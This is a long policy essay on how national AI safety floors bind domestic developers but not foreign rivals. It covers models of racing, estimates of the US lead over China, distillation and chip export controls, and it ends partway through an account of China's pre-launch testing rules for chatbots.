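# National AI safety floors and foreign developers outside their jurisdiction

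## What a national safety floor binds, and what may happen abroad

A national AI safety floor is a minimum set of safety duties that a country's law imposes on every AI developer it covers. The duties might include testing a new model for dangerous abilities, guarding it against theft, or telling the government promptly when something goes wrong. The European Union has adopted such rules, China has its own rules, and politicians and companies in the United States are still arguing about how strict the rules should be.

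A government can inspect and fine a company on its own soil, but it has far less power over a company that builds a competing model abroad and offers it over the internet. A developer is bound if a country can enforce its floor against it, and unbound otherwise. Racing means cutting or hurrying safety work for fear that a rival will get ahead. The worry is that a floor stops bound developers from racing each other but leaves them losing to unbound ones.

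In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a safety floor for the United States. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

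### Why a floor calms the developers it binds

Companies have their own reasons to make safe products, since customers prefer them and accidents cost money. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) grants this but argues that competition can still push a company's spending on safety below what it would choose if it were sure of coming first. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the problem with two numbers. A developer that follows safety procedures incurs a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while one that ignores them avoids that cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1. If coming first is worth enough, skipping the procedures can be the better strategy, even though in this model the careless developer itself bears the risk of disaster.

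A national safety floor stops all the developers it binds from moving faster by skipping required tests. A developer that runs the tests no longer has to wonder whether a domestic competitor is skipping them. So a company can sincerely support a law requiring work that it would not do alone.

There is some behavioural evidence that a national safety floor could also influence developers it doesn't bind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simple race game in which the unsafe choice was the faster one, and they based their choices partly on what their opponent had just done. If people respond to unsafe choices by making unsafe choices themselves, making one side more careful should make the other more careful too. AI companies may behave differently from people playing a game.

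*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) compares restraint by one company with a rule that binds all of them. Its scenario assumes a 75 percent chance of catastrophe when three imaginary labs compete for a commercial prize and each puts half its computing power into research. If one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, the other two reduce theirs only to 35 percent of their computing power, and the risk falls to 57 percent. A rule holding all three labs to the same low level lowers the risk to 6 percent, so the lone lab's cut achieves 27 percent of the rule's benefit.

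That rule limits speed directly, but most safety floors don't. When Gan instead makes every lab put 25 percent of its computing power into safety, up from 5, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The risk falls, but only to about 54 percent. The size of the increase in research is suspect because labs in this model get no benefit from serving customers, as real companies do. Some increase is plausible, though, because a floor ends competition over the required work but leaves companies competing over everything else.

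A floor also has to be enforced by somebody. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, model users, developers and regulators together. In their model a developer does better by complying only if

*u* × *x* × *z* > *c*

where *u* is the penalty, *x* the share of users who adopt AI systems, *z* the share of regulators who really enforce the rules, and *c* the cost of safe development. Take a penalty of 10, a cost of 3 and 80 percent of users adopting. If half the regulators do their job, the left side is 4 and compliance pays. If a quarter do, it is 2 and compliance doesn't. In the basic version regulators always save money by not enforcing, so someone has to reward the diligent ones. For an unbound developer *z* is zero, and no penalty, however frightening on paper, makes any difference.

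### The nearest unbound rival

Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how a safety floor shifts competitive pressure. Firms A and B work in the same country, and B is one month behind A. Firm C works abroad and is seven months behind A. Proper safety work delays a release by three months, and C does none.

| Situation | A releases | B releases | C releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody does the safety work | 1 January | 1 February | 1 August |
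| Only A does it | 1 April | 1 February | 1 August |
| A floor makes A and B do it | 1 April | 1 May | 1 August |
| Same floor, but C starts one month behind A | 1 April | 1 May | 1 February |

Without a floor, A can spend no more than a month on safety before B overtakes it. With a floor, A and B are both delayed by three months, so A stays ahead of B. Firm C gains three months on both but is still four months behind A. For the required work, A's main rival is now C, which is much further behind than B was.

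If C's gap were only one month, the same floor would put C in first place, two months ahead of A. Firm A would then have the same reason to cut corners as before the floor, but doing so would be illegal. It could accept second place, move its work abroad, or ask the government to lower the floor.

The leading bound developer keeps its place as long as the delay from the floor is shorter than its lead over the nearest unbound rival. The gap between A and B doesn't matter for required work, because the floor delays both of them, but it does matter for voluntary work. If A added two months of voluntary testing, B, which is one month behind, would overtake it. Safety may be most at risk just after a floor causes a developer to lose its lead, since players in the race experiment who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often.

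Seven months is a plausible figure. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. Lead here means how many months a developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival in what its models can do.

The illustration understates how far C could catch up because it counts only one release. If safety work delayed every generation of models by three months, C's gap would shrink from seven months to four, then to one, and C would take the lead in the third round. But this assumes that C learns nothing from A, which overstates C's gains. Real followers copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs, so slowing the leader slows them too. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American developers stopped completely, China would need about a year to draw level, well over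 the lead itself.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, sets out why that can happen. Each month the follower closes the gap by a fixed amount through its own research and by a fixed share of whatever gap remains through borrowing. Once the leader halts, the gap shrinks and there is less and less to borrow. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own at the moment of the halt, then

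catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

A six-month lead lasts twelve months if *u* is about 3.9, meaning the follower borrows about 80 percent of its progress. The twelve months are the AI Futures Project's own judgement, which Gan takes as an input, so the model isn't evidence for them. A sceptic could check how much of their progress Chinese developers borrow. If they do most of their own research, the lead would run out much sooner.

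A floor need not slow research. When Gan takes the extra computing power for safety from customers and leaves research alone, the leader loses revenue but keeps the same position against the foreign follower as with no floor. Two other rules do slow research when models are already very capable: a ceiling on monthly risk, and a ban on using the newest models for AI research. The danger from the leader's own models, taken alone, falls from 75 percent to 65 percent under the ceiling and 68 percent under the ban. But the worldwide chance of catastrophe rises from 80 percent to 97 percent under the ceiling and 87 percent under the ban, because the follower catches up just when both are most dangerous. These percentages come from the same invented scenario and are not forecasts. It therefore matters whether a floor reduces its developers' revenue or delays their research.

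### Which developers a law can reach

Whether the law binds C depends partly on its hook, the fact that brings a developer under the law. There are four main possible hooks.

| Hook | Who owes the duty | Does it reach C? | The way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of establishment | Companies with their seat in the country | No | Move the company, or develop through a foreign one |
| Place of training | Anyone who trains a model in the country's data centres | Only if C rents computing power there | Train elsewhere |
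| Place of sale | Anyone who offers the model to customers in the country | Yes, if C wants those customers | Leave the market, or sell a separate version there |
| Place of effect | Anyone whose system has effects in the country, for instance because people there use its output | Yes on paper, even if C sells nothing there | Keep staff and assets out of the country's reach |

A law based on the place of establishment or training is relatively easy to enforce because inspectors can reach the offices or machines, but it does not bind most foreign rivals. A law based on the place of sale creates a market-access condition, which is a duty on anyone who sells or offers a product in a market, wherever the seller is based. A, B and C then face the same terms for the same customers, though the law does not restrict what C does in other markets.

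A national law reaches furthest when it applies based on where an AI system has its effects. Almada (2025) points out in *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* that Article 2 of the Act covers providers anywhere in the world if people in the EU use their systems' output. But the law can cover a developer and still fail to bind it if the developer has no office, bank account or paying customers in Europe, and so has little to lose there.

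### Prediction 1: a floor calms racing only at home

The simplest expectation is that the home developers, A and B, stop cutting the required work and the foreign developer, C, carries on as before. Evidence for this would be that bound developers finish their tests even when a home rival is about to release, while unbound developers behave no differently. It would count against this expectation if home developers kept cutting the required work, perhaps because the regulator is weak and the fines are small, or if the floor led foreign developers to become more careful.

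The world may remain in danger even if a country's own AI developers are perfectly cautious. In Gan's scenario, the floor that takes computing power from customers lowers the worldwide chance of catastrophe from 80 to 57 percent, assuming the danger ends everywhere once the leader finishes developing its most powerful AI. If the foreign follower keeps going until it finishes too, the chance is 99 percent with or without the floor.

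### Prediction 2: the race moves abroad

Leakage occurs when a rule causes an activity, or market share, to move from a regulated place to an unregulated one. In AI, developers bound by the rule could stay where they are and lose their lead or their customers to developers who aren't bound by it. Companies could also train their next models or base themselves in a country with weaker requirements.

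If this prediction is right, unbound rivals should gain on bound ones faster after the duties take effect than they did before. Customers should drift towards models whose makers skip the required work, or developers should move the regulated activity itself abroad. Registering an office in another country is little evidence of such a move. A lead that holds steady, or shrinks at its old rate, would count against the prediction. The "because of the rule" part of the definition is hard to establish, because a follower can also catch up by buying more chips or getting better at distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). A shrinking lead after a new law is therefore weak evidence unless the timing fits and the other causes did not change.

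Losing the lead might also change how the follower behaves. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models countries deciding whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. When the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country holds off using it unless it catches up. On that account, a floor that gives away the lead could cause the follower to take risks sooner. In the race experiment, by contrast, being behind made people more reckless, but the unsafe choice there was a way of catching up, while the countries in the model are choosing whether to deploy what they already have.

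### Prediction 3: the floor spreads

A national safety floor can also spread beyond the jurisdiction that sets it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the worldwide spread of European rules the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and a 2020 book. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) distinguish two forms of it in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. In the de facto form, companies voluntarily apply EU rules outside the EU because one worldwide standard suits them. In the de jure form, other governments write EU-style rules into their own law.

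The de facto form depends on two decisions by a company like C. It has to decide whether to stay in the regulated market, and if it stays, whether to sell one version of its product everywhere or a careful version there and another one elsewhere. The floor spreads only if C stays and sells a single version. Bradford's theory names five conditions that make this likely:

1. The market is large. A developer with tens of millions of European users loses more by leaving than it would spend on complying.
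2. The regulator has the capacity to write and enforce good rules. Somebody at the agency must be able to read a developer's test results and notice what is missing.
3. The standards are strict. If Europe asks for outside testing and another country only for a published safety policy, a model ready for Europe is ready for both.
4. The targets can't easily move away. A hospital in Lyon that needs software to read scans will put up with a higher price and can't relocate to avoid the rule, whereas a training run can go to another data centre.
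5. The product is not worth splitting by market. Training a second, less careful model costs a great deal, while a label saying "you are talking to an AI" is easy to show to Europeans only.

The fifth condition probably matters most for safety floors, and how far it is met depends on what the floor requires. Changes made to a model during training remain in it wherever the developer sells it. A duty to test before release in one country is easier to confine to that country, since the developer can launch elsewhere first and test later.

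Siegmann and Anderljung list four reasons a foreign government may copy an EU rule: it likes the EU's blueprint, the EU promotes the rule in international bodies, the EU attaches conditions to trade, or companies that already comply lobby their own governments to put the same burden on local competitors. People who discuss the subject often cite lobbying, but Siegmann and Anderljung could find only one EU regulation, on environmental management, that had demonstrably spread that way. Almada adds that companies may just as well lobby against a rule they find burdensome, and that many countries lack the experts to run a copy of the AI Act.

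This prediction would be supported if foreign developers did the required safety work on models they sell outside the regulated market, or if foreign laws imposed recognisably similar duties. Separate model versions for different markets, withdrawals from the regulated market, and foreign laws that take a different approach would count against it.

If a foreign developer slows down after another country adopts a safety floor, that alone does not show that the floor caused it, because the developer or its government may have independently become worried about the same danger. The AI Futures Project thinks that China might follow an American slowdown because it too wants AI development to be safe. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two rival firms that can hold back without any government involvement, since a disaster would end the profits of both. If the risk is low and the firms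 care enough about the near term, they always race. At high risk they can hold back, and in a middle range either outcome is stable.

### Prediction 4: foreign rivalry lowers the floor at home

Unbound developers can also influence the law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments that see AI as an arms race profess support for responsible AI while delaying or weakening the rules that would bind their own industry. In the illustration, A asks for such a delay or weakening when C is one month behind.

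A government may also plan in advance to lower its floor in response to foreign competition. The AI Futures Project suggests setting the permitted level of risk at what the United States could achieve alone, then relaxing it if China speeds up and tightening it if China regulates too. A floor lowered under such a scheme would be working as designed, but people would still face more risk.

The prediction gains support if a government drops, delays or weakens a duty as foreign developers catch up, and loses support if the government keeps or expands it. The reasons politicians and companies give are weak evidence, because a company that dislikes a rule will cite foreign competition whether or not the rule puts it at a disadvantage. Which duties lawmakers drop is better evidence. If they keep the ones that take months and drop a reporting requirement that takes little work, fear of losing the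 lead is a poor explanation.

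## The American dispute over losing the lead to China

Opponents of AI safety rules in the United States often argue that a floor would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI and Google made similar arguments to the White House that March. OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned of "regulatory arbitrage", meaning AI development would move to wherever the rules were weakest. Google wrote of a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome".

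Many of the companies' objections were to state law. OpenAI complained of a "patchwork" of state rules, and Google wanted federal law to override them. A single national floor would answer that complaint, but not Cruz's, which is about how heavy the rules are. People who believe the United States is in a race with China can still support a floor. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries, and three years later he proposed a federal safety floor.

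Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, quotes these statements in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and replies that the argument against regulation needs three things to be true:

1. A burst of unregulated speed gives a country a lead that lasts.
2. Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
3. Getting there first makes the country safer, even allowing for the dangers of technology built in a hurry.

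The evidence is strongest against the claim that an American lead would last. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. A government that waits to write rules until it feels far enough ahead may never write them.

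But a short lead is also easier to lose, so it matters how long the tests take, and Abiri has less evidence on this. Britain's financial regulator cut authorisation times by 40 percent for firms in its supervised trial scheme. The American drug regulator's median review fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that included industry fees, though 9.9 months is still longer than most estimates of the entire American lead. These examples show that a regulator can become faster, but not that companies move faster with a regulator than without one.

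Whether being first makes a country safer depends on what it can do before its rivals catch up. Abiri grants that a year of superiority might be worth some risk if it let the United States secure its critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. If rivals acquire the same dangerous abilities a few months later, the country has gained very little from taking the risk.

The argument has had some political success. President Trump rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI soon after taking office in January 2025, calling its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American leadership. The House of Representatives also voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which did not become law. This fits the prediction that foreign rivalry lowers the floor at home, but not every foreign advance cited in support of the rescission could have led to it. On 27 January David Sacks,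 the president's AI adviser, wrote that R1, a week-old model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that Trump had been right to rescind the order. Trump had already made that decision, so R1 could hardly have caused it.

### What the rules would cost

In 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, tried to quantify how much safety rules would slow American AI development. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from the fact that America had about ten times as much computing power as China. Under the rules being discussed at the time, the largest companies would publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test their models for abilities such as building biological weapons, and report bad results to the government.

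Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests on budgets that Alexander put at $5 million and $15 million a year. Suppose a large company would pay $25 million for the same work. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the bill. People at AI companies told Alexander that the main costs would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or 1 percent. Alexander allowed another 1 percent for the likeliest next demands, which were outside audits and chips that report their location. The American advantage then becomes

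10 ÷ 1.02 ≈ 9.8

Alexander also estimated that ten times the computing power was worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, a 2 percent cost reduces that lead by log(1.02) ÷ log(10), or about 0.9 percent, which is three to six days.

In *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, published on Strange Loop Canon, Rohit Krishnan agreed with most of this but rejected the conclusion. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but Krishnan thinks it strains the business by far more than that because coordinating with it slows everybody else. Safety testers inside an AI company would do the same. Strict rules might also put off the young researchers AI companies most want to hire.

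Krishnan doesn't measure the strain, and admits that Facebook presumably employs its lawyers because they prevent something worse. Still, the objection applies to the weak point in Alexander's estimate. Alexander's informants had said that part of the burden would be delay, but Alexander converted it into a share of a training budget. A company that pays 2 percent more for every model stays a few days behind where it would have been, whereas a company that takes longer over every model falls further behind with each one.

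The two also disagree about whether safety rules might help America. Alexander argues that security measures against a runaway AI also protect against Chinese spies, and that location tags on chips would make smuggling harder. Krishnan replies that companies already guard models worth billions of dollars, and that better security slows China only if Chinese progress depends on theft, which did not seem to be the case in 2025.

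Events in 2026 have strengthened Krishnan's case on delay. Amodei's proposal would let the government block a release, and a company couldn't overcome a refusal by spending another 1 percent. Alexander had also assumed that China was content to follow a year or two behind and win by putting AI into factories and drones, but in July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model to date. China's latest five-year plan also shows signs of a stronger push towards AI that can match people at most work, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

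The tenfold advantage Alexander described has held up better. Epoch AI, a research group, found that Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the prominent Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But that advantage has not produced a lead of one to two years.

### How far ahead the United States is

The usual measure of the lead is how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Epoch AI calculates this with an index that combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score. For each day since 2023, it takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

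The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tests models for the US government. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance that a model solves a task is

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *δ* the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is one half. CAISI estimates both from all the results at once, much as an examiner can compare students and questions, and gives equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

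The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) made the most careful calculation for Kimi K3 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placing the model on two indexes, one from Epoch and one from the company Artificial Analysis. The Artificial Analysis index leans towards short coding problems and agentic work, in which a model uses tools over several steps.

| Estimate | Date | Chinese model or models | American lead |
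|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Best available each day | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as CAISI reads them | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 2 months |
| scaling01, on Epoch's index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
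| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Chinese developers in general | About 4 to 8 months |

DeepSeek and CAISI evaluated the same model, so the choice of tests must explain most of the six-month difference between their estimates. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of hard science questions, V4 scored 90 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished test that asks models to rewrite programs in another language, V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can practise for a public test, deliberately or not, and they choose which results to advertise. CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the result, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the scores, so its estimate deserves more weight than DeepSeek's.

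Kimi K3 caused more excitement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 beat the leading American models at building the visible parts of websites. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* repeated his view. Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks, on which K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 19 times and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 12 times. But scaling01 noticed that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent work and none tested hacking, biology or chemistry.

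Kimi K3 trailed the best American models by a wide margin when the British and American governments tested hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in browser software, the strongest American models got as far as running code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, and K3 did so in none. These tests were preliminary and covered a small set of tasks, but they are more useful for judging a safety floor than tests of website design, because a floor exists to control dangerous abilities. The British institute had earlier put the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier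 US models by a wide margin* (2026).

Some reports give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3 percent by October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These percentages are a poor guide to how many months China is behind, because a difference of 3 percent can represent a lot of work near the top of a test, where most models get most questions right.

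K3 matched American models about five months old, but Chinese developers may take longer than that to match today's best American model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that the fastest-improving Chinese companies would match it nearly nine months after its release, with a plausible range of roughly six and a half to twelve and a half months.

All the measurements in months count from a model's release date, which can be well after the model is finished. Anthropic's staff apparently had Mythos Preview about six weeks before the announcement. If a safety floor makes American companies hold finished models for a month of testing, the published lead shrinks by a month even though no Chinese developer has learned anything new. scaling01 suspects that K3 looked closer to the best American models than it was because American companies were holding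 back stronger models while the law on releasing them was unclear. That is a guess, but it is one more reason not to treat a shrinking lead as proof that the race has moved abroad. The dates when models finished training would be better evidence, if companies published them.

Four to eight months is a reasonable range for China's lag in mid-2026. Later reports conflict. China Daily's percentage was the lowest on record, while Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation took hold.

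### What a delay does to the lead

Suppose that American and Chinese developers each produce a new generation of models every six months, with the Americans seven months ahead. A floor then requires American developers to hold each finished model for one month before starting work on the next, which lengthens their cycle to seven months. They now produce 12 ÷ 7, or about 1.7, generations a year instead of two, so they lose about 1.7 months of progress each year. If the Chinese pace doesn't change, the American lead lasts about four years.

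For a lead of *L* months, a cycle of *T* months and a hold of *h* months, the lead runs out after

*L* × (*T* + *h*) ÷ *h* months

| Hold added to each six-month cycle | Progress lost per year | A 4-month lead lasts | A 7-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.9 months | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |
| One month | 1.7 months | 2.3 years | 4.1 years |
| Three months | 4 months | 1 year | 1.8 years |

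The same calculation works for the friction Krishnan describes. If compliance made every stage of the work take a tenth longer, a six-month cycle would take 6.6 months, the Americans would lose 1.1 months a year, and a seven-month lead would last a little over six years. Nobody knows whether a tenth is right, but the example shows how Krishnan could be right that the real burden is many times Alexander's estimate without the United States losing its lead any time soon.

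If developers instead train the next model during the hold, each model reaches customers a month late, but work on the next one starts on time. The lead in released models then falls from seven months to six and stays there.

The wording of the floor determines which of these happens. A duty to test before public release lets a company continue its research and even use the finished model for it. A duty to test before the company's own researchers may use the model could delay all its later work, especially once AI systems do much of the research. Testing will also slow the next model if it takes up engineers or computers needed to develop that model.

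Even if research continues during a hold, the company loses a month of sales from each new model, which could over time leave it with less money for computing power. The one-month figure applies only to models that pass, because a government that blocks a release until the developer fixes a problem sets no limit on the delay.

Four years is not a comfortable margin if the most important developments come in the next two. A country that expects AI to start improving itself soon should care about the size of its lead at that moment. By then, a one-month hold between generations would have cut a seven-month lead to about three and a half months. Krishnan makes the same point more generally, saying that a small delay hardly matters if progress is gradual but could matter enormously if the first country to build superhuman AI wins for good. On either view, a government has good reason to write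 the duty so that testing and research can overlap.

### Followers that learn from the leader

The sums so far ignore what Chinese developers borrow from American ones, and so overstate how fast they would catch up.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. China denied extracting American capabilities, according to the Associated Press in *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). During talks in July 2026, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November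 2026). In the same article, an American official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

Experiments show that distillation can transfer a good deal of one model's ability to another. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one with 32 billion parameters, the student scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics contest where R1 scored 79.8. A student with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9. From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation lets a developer reach broadly similar abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. Distillation can't supply everything, because models also learn to reason by trial and error, and a developer has to run that training itself.

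In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. They ask how large the gap between American and Chinese models would be if American companies slowed down.

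The model of borrowing in Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* gives a rough answer. Suppose Chinese developers are seven months behind and match the American pace, with half their progress coming from their own research and half from borrowing. The one-month hold between generations cuts the American pace to six-sevenths of what it was. Because borrowing shrinks along with the gap, the gap settles at five months' worth of progress instead of closing. If they borrow 80 percent of their progress, it settles at about 5.8 months. They overtake only if their own research alone is faster than the slowed American pace. The four-year figure is therefore close to a worst case, in which Chinese developers borrow nothing.

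Real borrowing won't follow such a simple rule, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows the true share. scaling01 found that Chinese scores on the Artificial Analysis index had risen faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. The faster rise could be a sign of distillation, but it could also mean that catching up is easier than leading, or that the fastest Chinese companies had a lucky year.

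A release hold delays distillation, because Chinese developers can't query a model that isn't on sale. If American research continues during the month of testing, the hold might even protect the lead. Krishnan's doubt that security rules would slow China also looks weaker than it did in 2025, since a floor could require developers to detect and block mass distillation as well as theft. It is uncertain how much that would help, because it is hard to sell a model to the public while hiding its answers from competitors.

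### Chip export controls

American restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China probably affect the lead far more than the cost of testing does. Alexander cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, for the computing power that each country would add in 2026. America would add 31 times as much as China if no chips were smuggled, and ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the United States allowed sales of advanced chips to China, it would add only about twice as much.

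If the advantage in computing power fell from tenfold to twofold, about 70 percent of the lead that a tenfold advantage gives would disappear, by the same conversion that turned a 2 percent cost into a few days. That is about eighty times the effect of Alexander's safety rules. The comparison is rough because the projections concern new chips, while the tenfold advantage covers all the computing power a country already has. But Alexander's figure for testing would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for his safety rules to have the larger effect. A rule that delayed every model by three months would reduce the lead much more than his rules would.

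Abiri is less impressed with export controls. Chinese companies stockpiled chips, rented computing power abroad and learned to use computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek trained a model that rivalled OpenAI's on chips designed to comply with the restrictions. Abiri also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no damage to innovation from the controls, although research spending by chip companies is weak evidence of what Chinese AI developers could have done with more chips. Krishnan notes that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called access to chips the company's biggest obstacle. Epoch AI expects export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production to keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years, and quotes Zhipu's chief executive as saying that the gap may be widening.

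Both views can be right. A tenfold advantage in computing power has produced a lead of only months, so such an advantage evidently can't keep a follower far behind while it is free to copy. Without the advantage, the lead might be even smaller.

Some people who oppose safety rules because of China also want to sell it chips. Alexander names Sacks as one of them. Supporters of chip sales argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology and less determined to make its own. They may sincerely believe this, but someone whose main concern was the size of the lead would probably worry about the chips first. This suggests that fear of China is not the only reason for opposing a floor. Anthropic supports a floor. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company called for tighter export controls and blamed unauthorised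 distillation for the shrinking gap. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures.

### Whether developers leave

OpenAI's warning about regulatory arbitrage implies that developers would move to escape a floor. Abiri's evidence on this is largely what companies and founders say they might do. In a 2025 consultation on copyright, OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly by how clear the rules are and how easy they are to follow. Anthropic warned the White House that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but its reason was a shortage of energy. In a British survey, 43 percent of technology founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, amid complaints about a lack of talent and of capital for growing companies.

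In none of these cases did a developer move because of a safety rule. A founder who is "considering" a move has not committed to one, and companies lobbying against a rule have an obvious reason to exaggerate. At most, the cases show that some companies would consider moving, and that they take energy, money and staff into account as well as the law.

Those other factors mostly favour staying in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and notes that most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whom Abiri cites, blames Europe's weakness in technology mainly on its capital markets, bankruptcy laws, immigration policy and rigid labour markets, and much less on its digital regulation. If she is right, a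 modest safety floor wouldn't be enough to drive companies out of a country that does well on the other factors.

Training runs are easier to move than companies. Anthropic told the White House that authoritarian governments were already courting American AI developers. A company could keep its offices in California and train its next model in a data centre abroad. An American safety floor that applied only to training inside the country would not cover that model, but a floor that applied to companies based in the United States or to models sold there would.

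Convincing evidence of leakage would be a company moving a training run abroad soon after a safety duty took effect, to a place where power and chips were no cheaper. But the likely destinations have cheap electricity, so it would be very hard to tell whether a company had moved for that or to avoid the duty.

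## China's own AI requirements and whom they cover

China has required companies to test their public chatbots and file them with the government since August 2023, although American opponents of a safety floor often talk as if Chinese developers had no rules to follow. The tests mostly cover the content of a model's output and have very little to do with whether the model could help someone make a weapon or escape its developer's control.

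### What a company must do before launch

China's main binding rules are in the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). A provider must use lawful training data, keep what users type confidential, and stop illegal content when it finds any. If the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means almost any general chatbot, the provider must also complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Usually the company tests its own model and sends the results to the CAC's provincial office, where officials test it with their own questions before the central office decides.

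The details of the test are in a national standard that took effect in November 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). It is formally a recommended standard, but officials use it in filing, so a company that wants to launch has good reason to follow it. The main steps are:

1. Sample every source of training data, and reject any source in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".
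2. Write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks, with at least 50 questions for each political or discrimination risk and 20 for each of the others.
3. Sample the model's answers. At least 90 percent must be free of all 31 risks.
4. Write 500 questions that the model must refuse and another 500 that it must answer. The second set includes China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer can't pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive.
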